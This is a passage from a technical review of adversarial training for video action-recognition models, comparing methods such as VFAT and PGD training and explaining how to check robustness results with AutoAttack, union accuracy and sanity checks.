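| 3D ResNet-18 | PGD | 42.5% | 30.4% | 24.5% | 102 |
| | OUDefend | 42.4% | 31.0% | 26.2% | 229 |
| | VFAT-S | 45.3% | 34.3% | 28.6% | 24 |
| | VFAT-WS | 44.5% | 35.7% | 31.3% | 40 |
| 3D Pre-activation ResNet-18 | PGD | 40.0% | 24.3% | 16.7% | 99 |
| | OUDefend | 41.4% | 25.2% | 18.1% | 236 |
| | VFAT-S | 44.7% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 23 |
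| | VFAT-WS | 44.2% | 39.2% | 37.6% | 40 |
| Video Swin Transformer | PGD | 40.2% | 27.1% | 22.1% | 372 |
| | OUDefend | 39.1% | 23.7% | 20.8% | 518 |
| | VFAT-S | 63.7% | 34.0% | 23.7% | 72 |
| | VFAT-WS | 61.7% | 46.2% | 37.3% | 115 |

**HMDB-51**

| Network | Training | Clean | ε = 10 | ε = 16 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D ResNet-18 | PGD | 15.7% | 11.8% | 10.6% | 61 |
| | OUDefend | 20.8% | 13.4% | 11.7% | 137 |
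| | VFAT-S | 35.2% | 22.0% | 18.6% | 14 |
| | VFAT-WS | 36.9% | 29.2% | 25.4% | 24 |
| 3D Pre-activation ResNet-18 | PGD | 15.4% | 11.6% | 11.4% | 59 |
| | OUDefend | 11.1% | 8.2% | 7.4% | 138 |
| | VFAT-S | 35.7% | 27.2% | 23.0% | 14 |
| | VFAT-WS | 36.7% | 28.3% | 25.5% | 24 |
| Video Swin Transformer | PGD | 18.5% | 11.8% | 11.0% | 220 |
| | OUDefend | 21.7% | 14.5% | 12.5% | 316 |
| | VFAT-S | 47.2% | 34.9% | 29.4% | 43 |
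| | VFAT-WS | 48.0% | 35.7% | 31.0% | 69 |

VFAT-WS has the highest accuracy under AutoAttack in every comparison, although the paper's PGD results raise doubts about how well its test attacks worked. At ε = 16, VFAT-WS leads PGD training by 6.8 to 20.9 points. The UCF-101 percentages differ by multiples of about 0.11, which suggests a test set of around 910 clips and a sampling error of roughly 1.5 points per figure. The lead over PGD training is well above that error, but the 2.7-point gap between VFAT-WS and VFAT-S on 3D ResNet-18 is less certain. VFAT-S takes about 60% as long to train, so it is a reasonable choice when computation is very limited.

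On HMDB-51, much of the advantage of VFAT-WS comes from better recognition of unaltered videos. The three networks lose more than half of their clean accuracy with PGD training but less than two points with VFAT-WS. At ε = 16, the PGD-trained networks keep 59% to 74% of their clean accuracy, compared with 65% to 69% for the VFAT-WS networks. This ratio favors the weaker PGD models, but it suggests that VFAT-WS helps mainly by avoiding PGD training's failure to learn the task.

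### The speed-up of nearly 490%

Wang and colleagues report a training speed-up of nearly 490% in their abstract. This figure comes from training the 3D Pre-activation ResNet-18 on UCF-101, which took 236 minutes with OUDefend and 40 minutes with VFAT-WS. The 196-minute difference is 4.9 times the VFAT-WS training time.

OUDefend is an unusually slow baseline, probably because the branch that enlarges the feature maps gives its filters many more positions to process. In these tests it took more than twice as long as plain PGD training on the two ResNets and was at most 1.6 points more robust on UCF-101 at ε = 16. VFAT-WS was about 2.5 times as fast as PGD training on the ResNets (40 minutes against 102) and 3.2 times as fast on the Video Swin Transformer. VFAT-S was a little over four times as fast on the ResNets.

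Even the factor of 2.5 depends on the number of PGD steps in the baseline, which Wang and colleagues don't report but which can be estimated by counting forward-and-backward passes. In each iteration, VFAT-WS attacks a weakly altered clip and a strongly altered one, then updates the weights on both attacked clips and the unattacked weak one. That makes five passes, as many as four-step PGD training. VFAT-S should need three, one for the attack and two for the update. Their times of 40 and 24 minutes fit this count exactly, at 8 minutes per pass.

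At that rate, the 102 minutes of PGD training correspond to about 12 attack steps, or somewhat fewer if the attack loop has other overheads. Five-step PGD training would take about 48 minutes. VFAT-WS would be only 1.2 times as fast as that, and its main advantage would be accuracy.

### How much comes from augmentation

VFAT-WS changes the training data as well as the attack. Wang and colleagues tested the components on 3D ResNet-18 and UCF-101, using AutoAttack at ε = 16. These are approximate values from their chart:

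| Training | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1% |
| Shifted detail, no attack | 4.7% |
| Single-step attack, no augmentation | 20% |
| Shifted detail and single-step attack (VFAT-W) | 27% |
| VFAT-WS | 32% |

The attack contributes most, adding about 19 points of accuracy on its own, while shifting the detail alone adds fewer than four. Once the attack is in place, shifting the detail adds about seven points, and the strong version with its consistency loss adds another five. VFAT-W also has a consistency loss in Wang and colleagues' equations, so the seven points may not all come from augmentation. Other design choices matter less. Replacing the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the Kullback–Leibler divergence lowered accuracy from about 32% to 30%, and a simpler mixing operation lowered it to 31%.

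Multi-step PGD training reached 24.5% on the same test, so the extra attack steps added about 4.5 points over a single step. Augmentation and consistency added about 12. The results don't show whether multi-step training with the same augmentation would beat VFAT-WS. Wang and colleagues say that every method used PGD as its inner attack, but they don't say whether the baselines received the frequency shifts, the mixing or any comparable augmentation. Without that information, the results support VFAT-WS as a whole method but don't show that one attack step is as good as many.

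The Video Swin Transformer's clean accuracy on UCF-101 was 59.9% with ordinary training and 63.7% with VFAT-S. Adversarial training normally lowers clean accuracy, so the augmentation in VFAT-S probably made up for a weak basic training recipe. Both VFAT methods may also benefit from including unattacked clips in the weight update.

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) shows how much unequal training recipes can distort comparisons between methods. It trained image models with more than twenty methods under shared settings. On CIFAR-10, plain PGD training had 44.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, and averaging the weights raised it to 50.5% with almost no extra training time. LIET, a single-step method, reached 50.0% in 37% of the time. Its accuracy was almost six points higher than that of plain PGD training, but half a point lower than that of PGD training with averaged weights.

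Wang and colleagues also present VFAT-WS as a remedy for overfitting to the training attack. They support this with a plot of accuracy under FGSM during training, but FGSM is a single-step attack, and a model can still resist it after catastrophic overfitting. Their AutoAttack results are better evidence that the final models had not overfitted in this way. An independent test would help, but the benchmark by Plinskiy and colleagues doesn't include adversarial training. All ten of its defences transform or clean the input.

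### Other ways to save computation

Some newer work on video saves computation after training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts*, adversarially trained models in which a small network, the router, sends each clip to one of several expert networks. They report a reduction of more than 60% in the computation needed to run the model. Each training epoch has three stages, with attacks on the router, the experts and the whole model, so the method is unlikely to reduce the computation needed for training.

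Another approach is to attack only part of each batch. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) picks the most informative examples, runs PGD on those and reports robustness comparable to full PGD training on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Attacking a share ρ of the examples while still training on all of them reduces compute from K + 1 to ρK + 1 times that of ordinary training. With K = 7 steps and ρ = 0.3, this is 3.1 instead of 8. The method does not require still images, but UCF-101 has far fewer training examples than CIFAR-10, so leaving most of them unattacked could do more harm.

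Methods that save information from earlier attacks are harder to apply to video because video takes so much memory. FGSM-PGI, for example, starts each attack from gradient information collected in earlier iterations. In Pan and Yao's tests on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, it used 18.6 GB of graphics memory, compared with 4.6 GB for FGSM. Storing one perturbation for every UCF-101 training clip, at 16 frames of 112×112 pixels and four bytes per value, would take about 23 GB, not counting the model.

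Starting training with smaller inputs is easier. Wong and colleagues used reduced ImageNet images for the first 12 of 15 epochs. An epoch took 20 minutes at the smallest size and 96 minutes at the largest. Training for a video classifier could also start with fewer frames per clip, as long as the last epochs use the full clip length and resolution, because the deployed model will face attacks at that size.

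## Testing whether the measured robustness is real

Robust accuracy is measured by searching for perturbations that make the model misclassify videos, and the search may miss some. If an attack leaves 30% of the test videos correctly classified, true robust accuracy on the test set is at most 30%. A stronger attack might fool the model on more videos, so a weak test can overestimate robustness but not underestimate it.

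Gradient masking is the hardest cause of such errors to notice. The model's gradients are close to zero or point in useless directions, so PGD makes little progress even though perturbations within the budget can still fool the model. After researchers had broken most published defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote a checklist against this and other mistakes, mainly for images, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still uses the checklist, along with AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks. The procedure below follows the checklist and adds steps for video.

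### Fix the clips, then measure clean accuracy

A video test has more settings than an image test, including clip length, frame sampling and the rule for combining clips into one label. Plinskiy and colleagues also list the gap between sampled frames, resizing and cropping, colour normalisation and the attack budget. An attack can target the scores of single frames, a clip or the whole video. If it fools the model on only one of several clips, the combined label may still be correct.

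The tester should set the frame sampling, test videos and attack budget before the first attack and keep them constant. If the software samples frames at random, an attack computed on one set of frames may fail because the classifier receives a different set, and that failure will look like robustness. Plinskiy and colleagues use deterministic sampling in their benchmark, VCR-Bench, and run all their main experiments on the same 100 Kinetics-400 videos, with a budget of 8/255.

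The next step is to measure clean accuracy on exactly the clips that the attacks will use, since no later result can exceed it. At an accuracy of about 50%, increasing the number of videos from 100 to 1,000 reduces the standard error from 5 percentage points to 1.6.

### Attack for longer than in training

A model trained against a five-step attack may still fail against a fifty-step one, so the test attack needs more steps than the training attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps until the attack stops improving. *MemLoss* (2025) gives an example of a converged attack, in which raising the number of PGD steps from 40 to 1,000 lowered a CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy only from 52.23% to 52.10%.

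More steps don't make up for a bad step size. Croce and Hein (2020) found in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that PGD's loss levels off after a few iterations, often well below the highest loss available. Kinfu and Vidal found that the range of good step sizes can be narrow on video. The tester should therefore try several step sizes, and also start the attack from several random points inside the budget, since it can fail from one start and succeed from another. Carlini and colleagues mention ten starts as effective. The attack on a video counts as successful if any run fools the classifier.

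An iterative attack should also lower accuracy more than a single-step attack does. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) examines Sabre, a published defence that was more accurate under 100 steps of PGD than under one step of FGSM in its original evaluation. Its developers should have taken that result as a sign that the attack wasn't working. Correcting one line of code was enough to break the defence.

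### Add AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that nobody has to tune an attack by hand for each new defence. It has four parts:

- **APGD with the ordinary classification loss.** APGD is a version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It begins with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if it has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best perturbation so far.
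- **APGD with a different loss.** This run aims at nine wrong labels in turn, those with the highest scores on the unaltered input.
- **FAB.** This attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- **Square Attack.** This black-box attack tries random changes and uses no gradients.

The second loss deals with one common form of gradient masking. Suppose a model gives the correct label a score of 10 and the next two labels scores of 8 and 5. Its probability for the correct label is about 88%, and the gradient is usable. If the developer multiplies all scores by 100, the predicted labels stay the same, but the probability rounds to 100% and the gradient of the ordinary loss rounds to zero. Croce and Hein therefore use a ratio, the DLR (difference of logits ratio) loss:

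$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the score of the correct label, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, the loss is −2/5 = −0.4 before the multiplication and −200/500 = −0.4 after it. The version used to push the classifier toward a particular wrong label has a slightly different denominator, but multiplying the scores doesn't change its value either.

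Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 image models with deterministic defences. Under this attack, 48 of the models were less accurate than their original papers had reported, 13 of them by more than 10 points. The table gives four of the CIFAR-10 results. The first two rows are adversarially trained models from Mądry et al. and Wong et al., and the last two are defences published in 2020 by Pang et al. and Xiao et al.

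| Model | Clean | APGD, ordinary loss | APGD, DLR loss | FAB | Square | All four | Reported earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Wong | 83.3% | 45.9% | 43.2% | 43.7% | 53.3% | 43.2% | 46.1% |
| Pang | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| Xiao | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

The adversarially trained models lost about three points. Pang's model appeared almost unaffected under one loss but had no robustness under the other. In the last row, Square Attack did more damage than any gradient-based attack. This is a typical sign of gradient masking, because an attacker who can see the weights should do at least as well as one who can't.

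AutoAttack takes a lot of compute on video. A clip that stays correctly classified throughout needs about 1,900 gradient steps and up to 5,000 further queries. For 1,000 such clips, the gradient steps alone take as many passes as 33 epochs of five-step adversarial training on UCF-101, so testers usually attack a subset. The 5,000 queries are for Square Attack, a black-box attack, and that number is a setting for images. Black-box attacks tend to need many more queries on video, so a low success rate for Square Attack is poor evidence that the gradients are sound.

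### Attack every component of the defence

Some defences add a component to the classifier, such as a network that cleans the video first. An adaptive attack takes this component into account. Carlini and colleagues call adaptive attacks the most important part of any evaluation and consider tests without them of very limited use.

If the component is differentiable, the attacker computes gradients through it as through any other layer. Otherwise, the attacker can run the real component on the forward pass and use the gradient of a simple substitute on the backward pass, which is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). *Keep It Real* (2025) shows why a differentiable component should be tested both ways. It tested a defence that compresses and reconstructs images before classification. With one compression model, the defence did well against attacks that used the model's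 own gradients, but accuracy collapsed under black-box attacks and attacks with substitute gradients.

Plain adversarial training adds no components to the model, so an ordinary white-box attack on the network covers the whole system. Lo and Patel tested their multi-attack defence, which has additional parts, with an adaptive attack.

### Test held-out attacks and report the union

The attacks up to this point may all be of the type used in training. Carlini and colleagues warn that testing only with the training attack will probably overestimate robustness, since the model may have learned patterns specific to that attack. A video test should therefore include attack types not used in training, such as border or flickering attacks for a model trained on dense PGD.

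Many papers then average the results. The mean is useful if each attack is about equally likely and the attacker doesn't choose between them, but a real attacker will use whichever one works. Union accuracy measures performance against such an attacker:

$$A_{\text{union}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\min_{a}\,\mathbf{1}\big[F_\theta(a(X_n)) = y_n\big]$$

The symbol **1** stands for 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and a runs over all tested conditions, including the unaltered clip. A video counts only if the model classifies it correctly every time. For example:

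| Video | Unaltered | Dense PGD | Border | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 2 | correct | wrong | correct | wrong |
| 3 | correct | correct | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Accuracy | 100% | 75% | 75% | 50% |

Union accuracy cannot exceed the worst single result, because the model also classifies every video counted in the union correctly under the worst attack. The two are equal only if the other attacks fool no additional videos. In the example, each attack fools a different video, so union accuracy is 25 points below the worst single result, while the mean of the three conditions is 83%. The results for Xiao's model above show the same effect. Mean accuracy across the four attacks is 43.0%, accuracy under the worst attack is 20.4%, and union accuracy is 18.5%.

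In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), a model trained to withstand three kinds of perturbation budget at once reached 58.4% accuracy against all three on MNIST digits, an easy dataset. Simpler ways of combining the attacks in training reached at most 42.1%. Published papers often give only separate results for each attack. The lowest of these is an upper limit on accuracy against all the attacks together, but separate results don't give the actual figure.

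Even a high union accuracy measures robustness only to the attacks tested. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) describes an attacker who combines two types of attack, using part of the allowed perturbation to rotate and shift the image and the rest to add pixel noise. Such combinations can fool models trained to resist both types separately.

### An attack should never raise accuracy

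One check needs no new experiment. The budget always allows the attacker to change nothing, since δ = 0 lies inside every ε-ball. The worst allowed perturbation is therefore at least as bad for the model as no perturbation, so accuracy under a worst-case attack cannot exceed clean accuracy on the same clips. (An attack that has to cover part of the picture, such as a printed sticker, is an exception.)

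A real attack can break this rule because PGD normally returns the perturbation from its last step, even if the original clip was harder for the model. If accuracy rises under attack, either the attack did worse than leaving the clips unaltered or something else differed between the two measurements. Testers can prevent the first problem by counting a video as robust only if the model also classifies the unaltered clip correctly.

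Two of the main studies of adversarial training on video contain results that fail the check.

### Kinfu and Vidal's generative defence

Kinfu and Vidal proposed two defences that clean the video before classification. 3D APE-GAN has a generator G, which tries to turn an attacked clip back into the original, and a discriminator D, which tries to tell restored clips from real ones. They train against each other:

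$$\min_{G}\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\gamma_1\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(G(X+\delta),X\big)+\gamma_2\big(\log D(X)-\log D(G(X+\delta))\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the mean squared difference between the restored clip and the original. The second rewards the generator for clips that the discriminator classifies as real, and γ₁ and γ₂ set the balance between the two terms. 3D APE-GAN passes the restored clip to an ordinary classifier. Generative adversarial training (Generative AT) instead trains the generator and the classifier together, with a classification loss on the restored clips.

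The results under PGD on UCF-101 look far better than those of adversarial training alone:

| Defence | Clean | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 | ε = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising curriculum, no generator | 61.1% | 42.2% | 29.2% | 21.0% | 17.2% |
| 3D APE-GAN | 81.6% | 69.7% | 59.8% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| Generative AT | 81.1% | 72.6% | 63.8% | 56.6% | 51.3% |

Kinfu and Vidal note that 3D APE-GAN's generator wasn't attacked because it is a preprocessing step. Without it, the classifier has only 2.38% accuracy at ε = 8, so nearly all of the protection comes from the generator. The figures apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the generator, and they aren't comparable with the white-box result for the curriculum.

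The image version of this defence failed an adaptive test. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) ran their attack on the generator and classifier together instead of the classifier alone, with no other change. The attack succeeded on every test image. It has no fixed limit on how much it can change an image, so the size of the changes is more informative than the success rate. Their average Euclidean size rose from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST, so the generator made the attack only somewhat harder. The generator also increased the damage, because the restored images were an average distance of 5.8 from the originals, compared with 4.3 for the attacked images. Nobody has published the same test on the video version, but it has the same weakness in principle.

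In a separate experiment with several attack types on 100 videos, Generative AT had 79.3% accuracy without an attack and higher accuracy under four of the five attacks:

| Condition | Accuracy of Generative AT |
|---|---|
| No attack | 79.3% |
| Frame saliency, one-shot | 85.1% |
| Frame saliency, iterative | 86.3% |
| Masked PGD | 81.9% |
| Frame border | 86.6% |
| Flickering | 58.1% |

The mean over the five attacks is 79.6%, slightly above clean accuracy, while union accuracy can't be higher than 58.1%.

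Different test videos could explain the results for the first four attacks. Kinfu and Vidal don't say whether every column uses the same 100 videos, and with two random samples of 100 videos each, a gap of seven points is only about 1.4 standard errors. Each attack result is described as an average of three experiments with different settings. Three accuracies on 100 videos can average 85.0% or 85.3% but not 85.1%, so the calculation must have differed in some way from the description.

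Another possible explanation is that the generator, which receives only attacked clips in the training formula, removes perturbations well but damages clips that have none. The classifier, trained on the generator's output, would then handle restored attacked clips better than restored clean ones. This fits the results for 3D APE-GAN, which has an ordinary classifier and whose accuracy does fall under every attack, from 92.7% to between 55.3% and 76.6%. Gradient masking is also possible, but only an attack through the generator could reveal it, and the generator was not attacked.

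### Wang and colleagues' results on HMDB-51

In the second, larger case, all nine models that Wang and colleagues trained on HMDB-51 with the older methods (plain PGD training, OUDefend and the adaptive method) were more accurate under PGD attack than on clean videos, even at ε = 16. The table shows three of these models, with an undefended network and a VFAT-WS model for comparison.

| Network and training | Clean | PGD, ε = 10 | PGD, ε = 16 | AutoAttack, ε = 10 |
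|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D ResNet-18, ordinary | 37.93% | 7.09% | 5.31% | 3.10% |
| 3D ResNet-18, PGD | 15.72% | 26.42% | 24.43% | 11.81% |
| 3D Pre-activation ResNet-18, OUDefend | 11.07% | 27.60% | 26.79% | 8.19% |
| Video Swin Transformer, PGD | 18.52% | 32.18% | 30.48% | 11.81% |
| 3D ResNet-18, VFAT-WS | 36.90% | 31.59% | 28.49% | 29.15% |

Chance differences between test subsets can't explain this. Nearly all the HMDB-51 percentages, both clean and attacked, correspond to whole numbers of clips in a test set of 1,355. For the PGD-trained 3D ResNet-18, 15.72% is 213 clips and 26.42% is 358. Even if the clean and attacked results came from different random samples of this size, the gap would be about seven standard errors. A systematic difference, such as different preprocessing in the clean test, remains possible.

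The PGD attack was weaker than it could have been. AutoAttack left only 160 clips correctly classified at the same budget, so PGD missed a successful perturbation for at least 198 of the clips that survived it. Wang and colleagues don't report the number of steps, the step size or the number of restarts for the PGD test. The attack code does work in general, since it reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 7.09%. The attacks were probably not transferred from another model, because Wang and colleagues call both tests adaptive and their method adds nothing to the model at test time.

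A weak attack explains why accuracy fell too little, but not why it rose by more than ten points. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found one way this can happen, which they call label leaking. A single-step attack uses the correct label to compute a simple, predictable change, and a model trained on such changes can learn to infer the label from them. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports that the effect can occur in any network trained on single-step examples, even if the attack doesn't use the correct label. But Kurakin and colleagues found that it disappears with iterative attacks. Label leaking also doesn't fit the pattern here, because the VFAT methods are the ones that train on single-step attacks, and none of their models shows the anomaly on HMDB-51.

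The older methods may have trained only on attacked clips, so unaltered clips would be unlike their training data, whereas VFAT-WS includes unaltered clips in every update. Gradient masking could also have misdirected PGD. Separate results for the four parts of AutoAttack would help test this, but Wang and colleagues give only the combined figure and don't discuss the anomaly.

Which test was at fault affects the comparison between methods. If only the PGD attack was at fault, the AutoAttack results are still valid, and the weak attack made the older methods look better than they are. At ε = 16, VFAT-WS leads PGD training on 3D ResNet-18 by 4.1 points under PGD and by 14.8 under AutoAttack. If the clean test was at fault, AutoAttack may share the error. It starts from inputs that the model classifies correctly, so its result can't exceed clean accuracy, and a clean score that is too low lowers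 the AutoAttack score too. VFAT-WS's lead on HMDB-51 would then be exaggerated.

### Accuracy should fall as the budget grows

A second check compares accuracy at different perturbation budgets. Every perturbation allowed at ε = 10 is also allowed at ε = 16, so if the attack works, accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. Accuracy must also fall to about chance once the budget is large enough. With ε = 128/255, an attacker can turn every clip into the same uniform grey, so a model tested on UCF-101 should get about 1% right.

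The table shows how fast accuracy falls for the model that Kinfu and Vidal trained at a fixed ε = 8 and for two of the pre-activation ResNets that Wang and colleagues trained on UCF-101.

| Model | Test attack | Smaller budget | Larger budget | Points lost per 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinfu and Vidal, fixed ε = 8 | PGD | 39.9% at 4 | 10.6% at 15 | 2.7 |
| The same model | PGD | 13.6% at 12 | 10.6% at 15 | 1.0 |
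| Wang and colleagues, PGD training | PGD | 36.15% at 10 | 33.08% at 16 | 0.5 |
| The same model | AutoAttack | 24.29% at 10 | 16.70% at 16 | 1.3 |
| VFAT-WS | PGD | 44.29% at 10 | 43.4% at 16 | 0.15 |
| The same model | AutoAttack | 39.23% at 10 | 37.58% at 16 | 0.3 |

Accuracy usually falls more slowly at large budgets, because smaller budgets have already fooled the easy videos. The fairest comparison is therefore with the second row, and VFAT-WS still loses accuracy only about a seventh as fast under PGD. At ε = 10, it also classifies one more clip correctly than it does on clean videos, where its accuracy is 44.18%. Raising the budget by 60% fooled only eight more clips out of about 910, which suggests that the attack had stopped using the extra budget.

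Under AutoAttack, accuracy falls more steeply with ε for the PGD-trained model but only slightly for VFAT-WS, which keeps 85% of its clean accuracy at ε = 16. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench keeps 80% at ε = 8. The comparison is loose because the datasets differ, and the consistency loss in VFAT-WS may really make the network less sensitive to perturbations. Still, a result this good should be tested with budgets up to 128/255, more queries for Square Attack and perturbations computed on another model.

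Some of the accuracies under AutoAttack on HMDB-51 rise as the perturbation budget grows. With the adaptive method on 3D ResNet-18, accuracy rises from 11.68% at ε = 10 to 12.23% at ε = 12. The increase is small, but a reliable worst-case test should not produce it.

There is also a misprint in the paper's comparison of nine other attacks on UCF-101. In the row for VFAT-S on the pre-activation ResNet, the last attack result and the average are swapped. The nine results average 32.40%, not the printed 37.03%.

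### What VCR-Bench measured

A shared test protocol would make such problems easier to find. VCR-Bench covers 30 video classifiers and 14 attacks, and it records the settings of every run, including the random seed and how clips were sampled. Plinskiy and colleagues report average results for 19 undefended models. TAdaFormer, which adapts its processing to each frame, had the highest robust accuracy at 40.4%, followed by VideoMAEv2 at 28.6%. R(2+1)D, a convolutional network, had the lowest at 10.8%. High clean accuracy didn't help much, since UniFormerV2 had the highest clean accuracy (86.7%) but a robust accuracy of 27.0%, slightly below the 28.5% of the older TSM, whose clean accuracy was only 63.1%.

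These are means over attacks of very unequal strength. Averaged over all models, accuracy was between 3.8% and 9.2% under five attacks but 65.0% and 67.0% under the other two. The mean over all seven is 23.7%, while union accuracy is at most 3.8%. The two weak attacks account for four-fifths of the seven-attack mean, so if the ranking of models averages the same seven, it mostly reflects accuracy under those two.

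Plinskiy and colleagues suggest that TAdaFormer leads because of how it combines evidence over time. Another possible explanation is that the attacks stopped too soon. They ran for an average of 18.9 iterations on this model, close to the white-box limit of 20, compared with 11 to 16 on nearly all the others. Doubling the limit would show whether the lead remains.

VCR-Bench can also run an attack with or without access to the defence, a distinction that the results for the generative defence above don't make. But its defences don't include adversarial training, so studies of adversarial training on video still lack a common reference point, and each study's robustness figures have been checked only with its own attack code.

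## How far training on one attack type protects against others

Adversarial training usually uses examples from one attack type, but an attacker can choose another. To measure how well the protection carries over, Lo and Patel trained four versions of a pretrained 3D ResNeXt-101 on UCF-101, each against a different attack. One attack used PGD to make small changes across the whole frame (ε = 4/255). The other three could change pixels to any value, but only within a rectangle, a border or 100 scattered pixels. Lo and Patel then tested each version against all four attacks, with the same settings as in training.

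| Trained on | Clean | Dense PGD | Rectangle | Border | Salt-and-pepper | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean videos only | 89.0% | 3.3% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| Dense PGD | 78.6% | 49.0% | 5.0% | 0.6% | 67.1% | 0.3% |
| Rectangle | 82.6% | 12.5% | 69.0% | 54.0% | 17.6% | 7.9% |
| Border | 84.6% | 7.1% | 3.9% | 80.5% | 12.2% | 2.1% |
| Salt-and-pepper | 83.5% | 36.9% | 2.6% | 0.7% | 69.5% | 0.2% |

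Each attack does the least damage to the model trained on it. The model trained on dense PGD also does well against salt-and-pepper noise, but a border attack makes it misclassify more than 99% of the videos. Its mean accuracy over the five conditions is 40.1%, but it classifies only about three videos in a thousand correctly under every attack.

### How much of the gain carries over

The raw accuracies are hard to compare, because some attacks are easier to resist than others. A fairer measure is the share of a specialist's gain that another model also achieves, where the specialist is the model trained on the test attack itself:

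$$\text{carry-over} = \frac{A_{\text{transferred}} - A_{\text{undefended}}}{A_{\text{specialist}} - A_{\text{undefended}}}$$

Under salt-and-pepper noise, the undefended model has 8.4% accuracy and the specialist 69.5%, a gain of 61.1 points. The model trained on dense PGD reaches 67.1%, a gain of 58.7 points, or 96% of the specialist's gain. On this measure, 0% means that training did not change accuracy under the attack, and a negative value means that it made the model slightly worse.

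| Trained on | Tested on dense PGD | Tested on rectangle | Tested on border | Tested on salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense PGD | 100% | 7% | −1% | 96% |
| Rectangle | 20% | 100% | 66% | 15% |
| Border | 8% | 5% | 100% | 6% |
| Salt-and-pepper | 74% | 3% | −1% | 100% |

Carry-over is 20% or less in nine of the twelve combinations where the training and test attacks differ. In the other three, it is high enough to be useful in practice.

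All the attacks ran for only five steps, and Kinfu and Vidal criticize them as weak. This makes the high accuracies in the table less certain than the low ones. If a five-step border attack fools a model on 99.4% of videos, the model has no useful protection against border attacks, but the 67.1% accuracy under salt-and-pepper noise might fall with more steps or several random starts.

### Why the protection is uneven

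The strength of the attacks explains part of the pattern. On the rough measure used earlier (pixels changed times largest change), salt-and-pepper noise is about half as strong as dense PGD, the rectangle is 4.6 times as strong and the border is 21 times as strong. Carry-over from dense PGD training falls as strength rises, from 96% for salt-and-pepper noise to 7% for the rectangle and −1% for the border. Training on dense PGD makes the model less sensitive to a change in any pixel, which also limits the effect of salt-and-pepper noise on 100 random pixels. The rectangle and the border are far stronger than the attack used in training.

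Attack strength can't be the whole explanation, because training on the much stronger rectangle attack gives only 20% carry-over to dense PGD. The rectangle leaves about 93% of each frame intact, so a model can learn to discount the damaged region and use the rest. It can't do this under dense PGD, which alters the whole frame.

Feature maps published by Lo and colleagues support this explanation. In an undefended network, a border attack produced the strongest activations at the edges of the frame. In a network trained on border attacks, activations there were almost zero. The trained network has learned to ignore the edges, which barely reduces clean accuracy but doesn't help against a rectangle placed in the middle of the frame.

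This also suggests why 66% of the gain carries over from rectangles to borders but only 5% from borders to rectangles. Lo and Patel's rectangles appear at random positions, and about 42% of those positions overlap the outer ten pixels of the frame, which is about 17 frames in a 40-frame clip. Training on rectangles therefore includes damage at the edges as well as in the middle, while training on borders includes damage only at the edges.

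Lo and Patel explain transfer by similarity. They group dense PGD with salt-and-pepper noise, and rectangle attacks with border attacks, and assume that attacks in the same group have similar distributions. The groups do predict where the high values appear. But similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why the result is 66% in one direction and 5% in the other.

### Keeping the region and changing the arithmetic

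In *MultAV*, Lo and Patel trained models on ordinary attacks and tested them on versions that change the same region but multiply or divide its colour values. For comparison, they also trained a separate model on each multiplicative attack. The experiment helps to separate the effect of where an attack acts from the effect of how it changes the values there.

| Attack | Undefended | Trained on additive version | Trained on multiplicative version | Carry-over |
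|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, limit on each value | 7.2% | 41.6% | 47.0% | 86% |
| Dense, Euclidean limit | 2.7% | 9.9% | 16.2% | 54% |
| Rectangle | 2.3% | 42.5% | 44.1% | 96% |
| Border | 0.3% | 51.2% | 66.4% | 77% |
| Salt-and-pepper | 4.0% | 54.7% | 55.5% | 98% |

Lo and Patel emphasise the losses, which reach 15.1 points for the border, but more of the protection carries over here than in the matrix above. A model trained to resist changes in a region keeps most of that resistance when the changes follow a different rule. The loss also depends on the network. When Lo and Patel added 3D denoising layers, the loss under the first attack in the table grew from 5.4 to 11.2 points.

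### When training on one attack makes another worse

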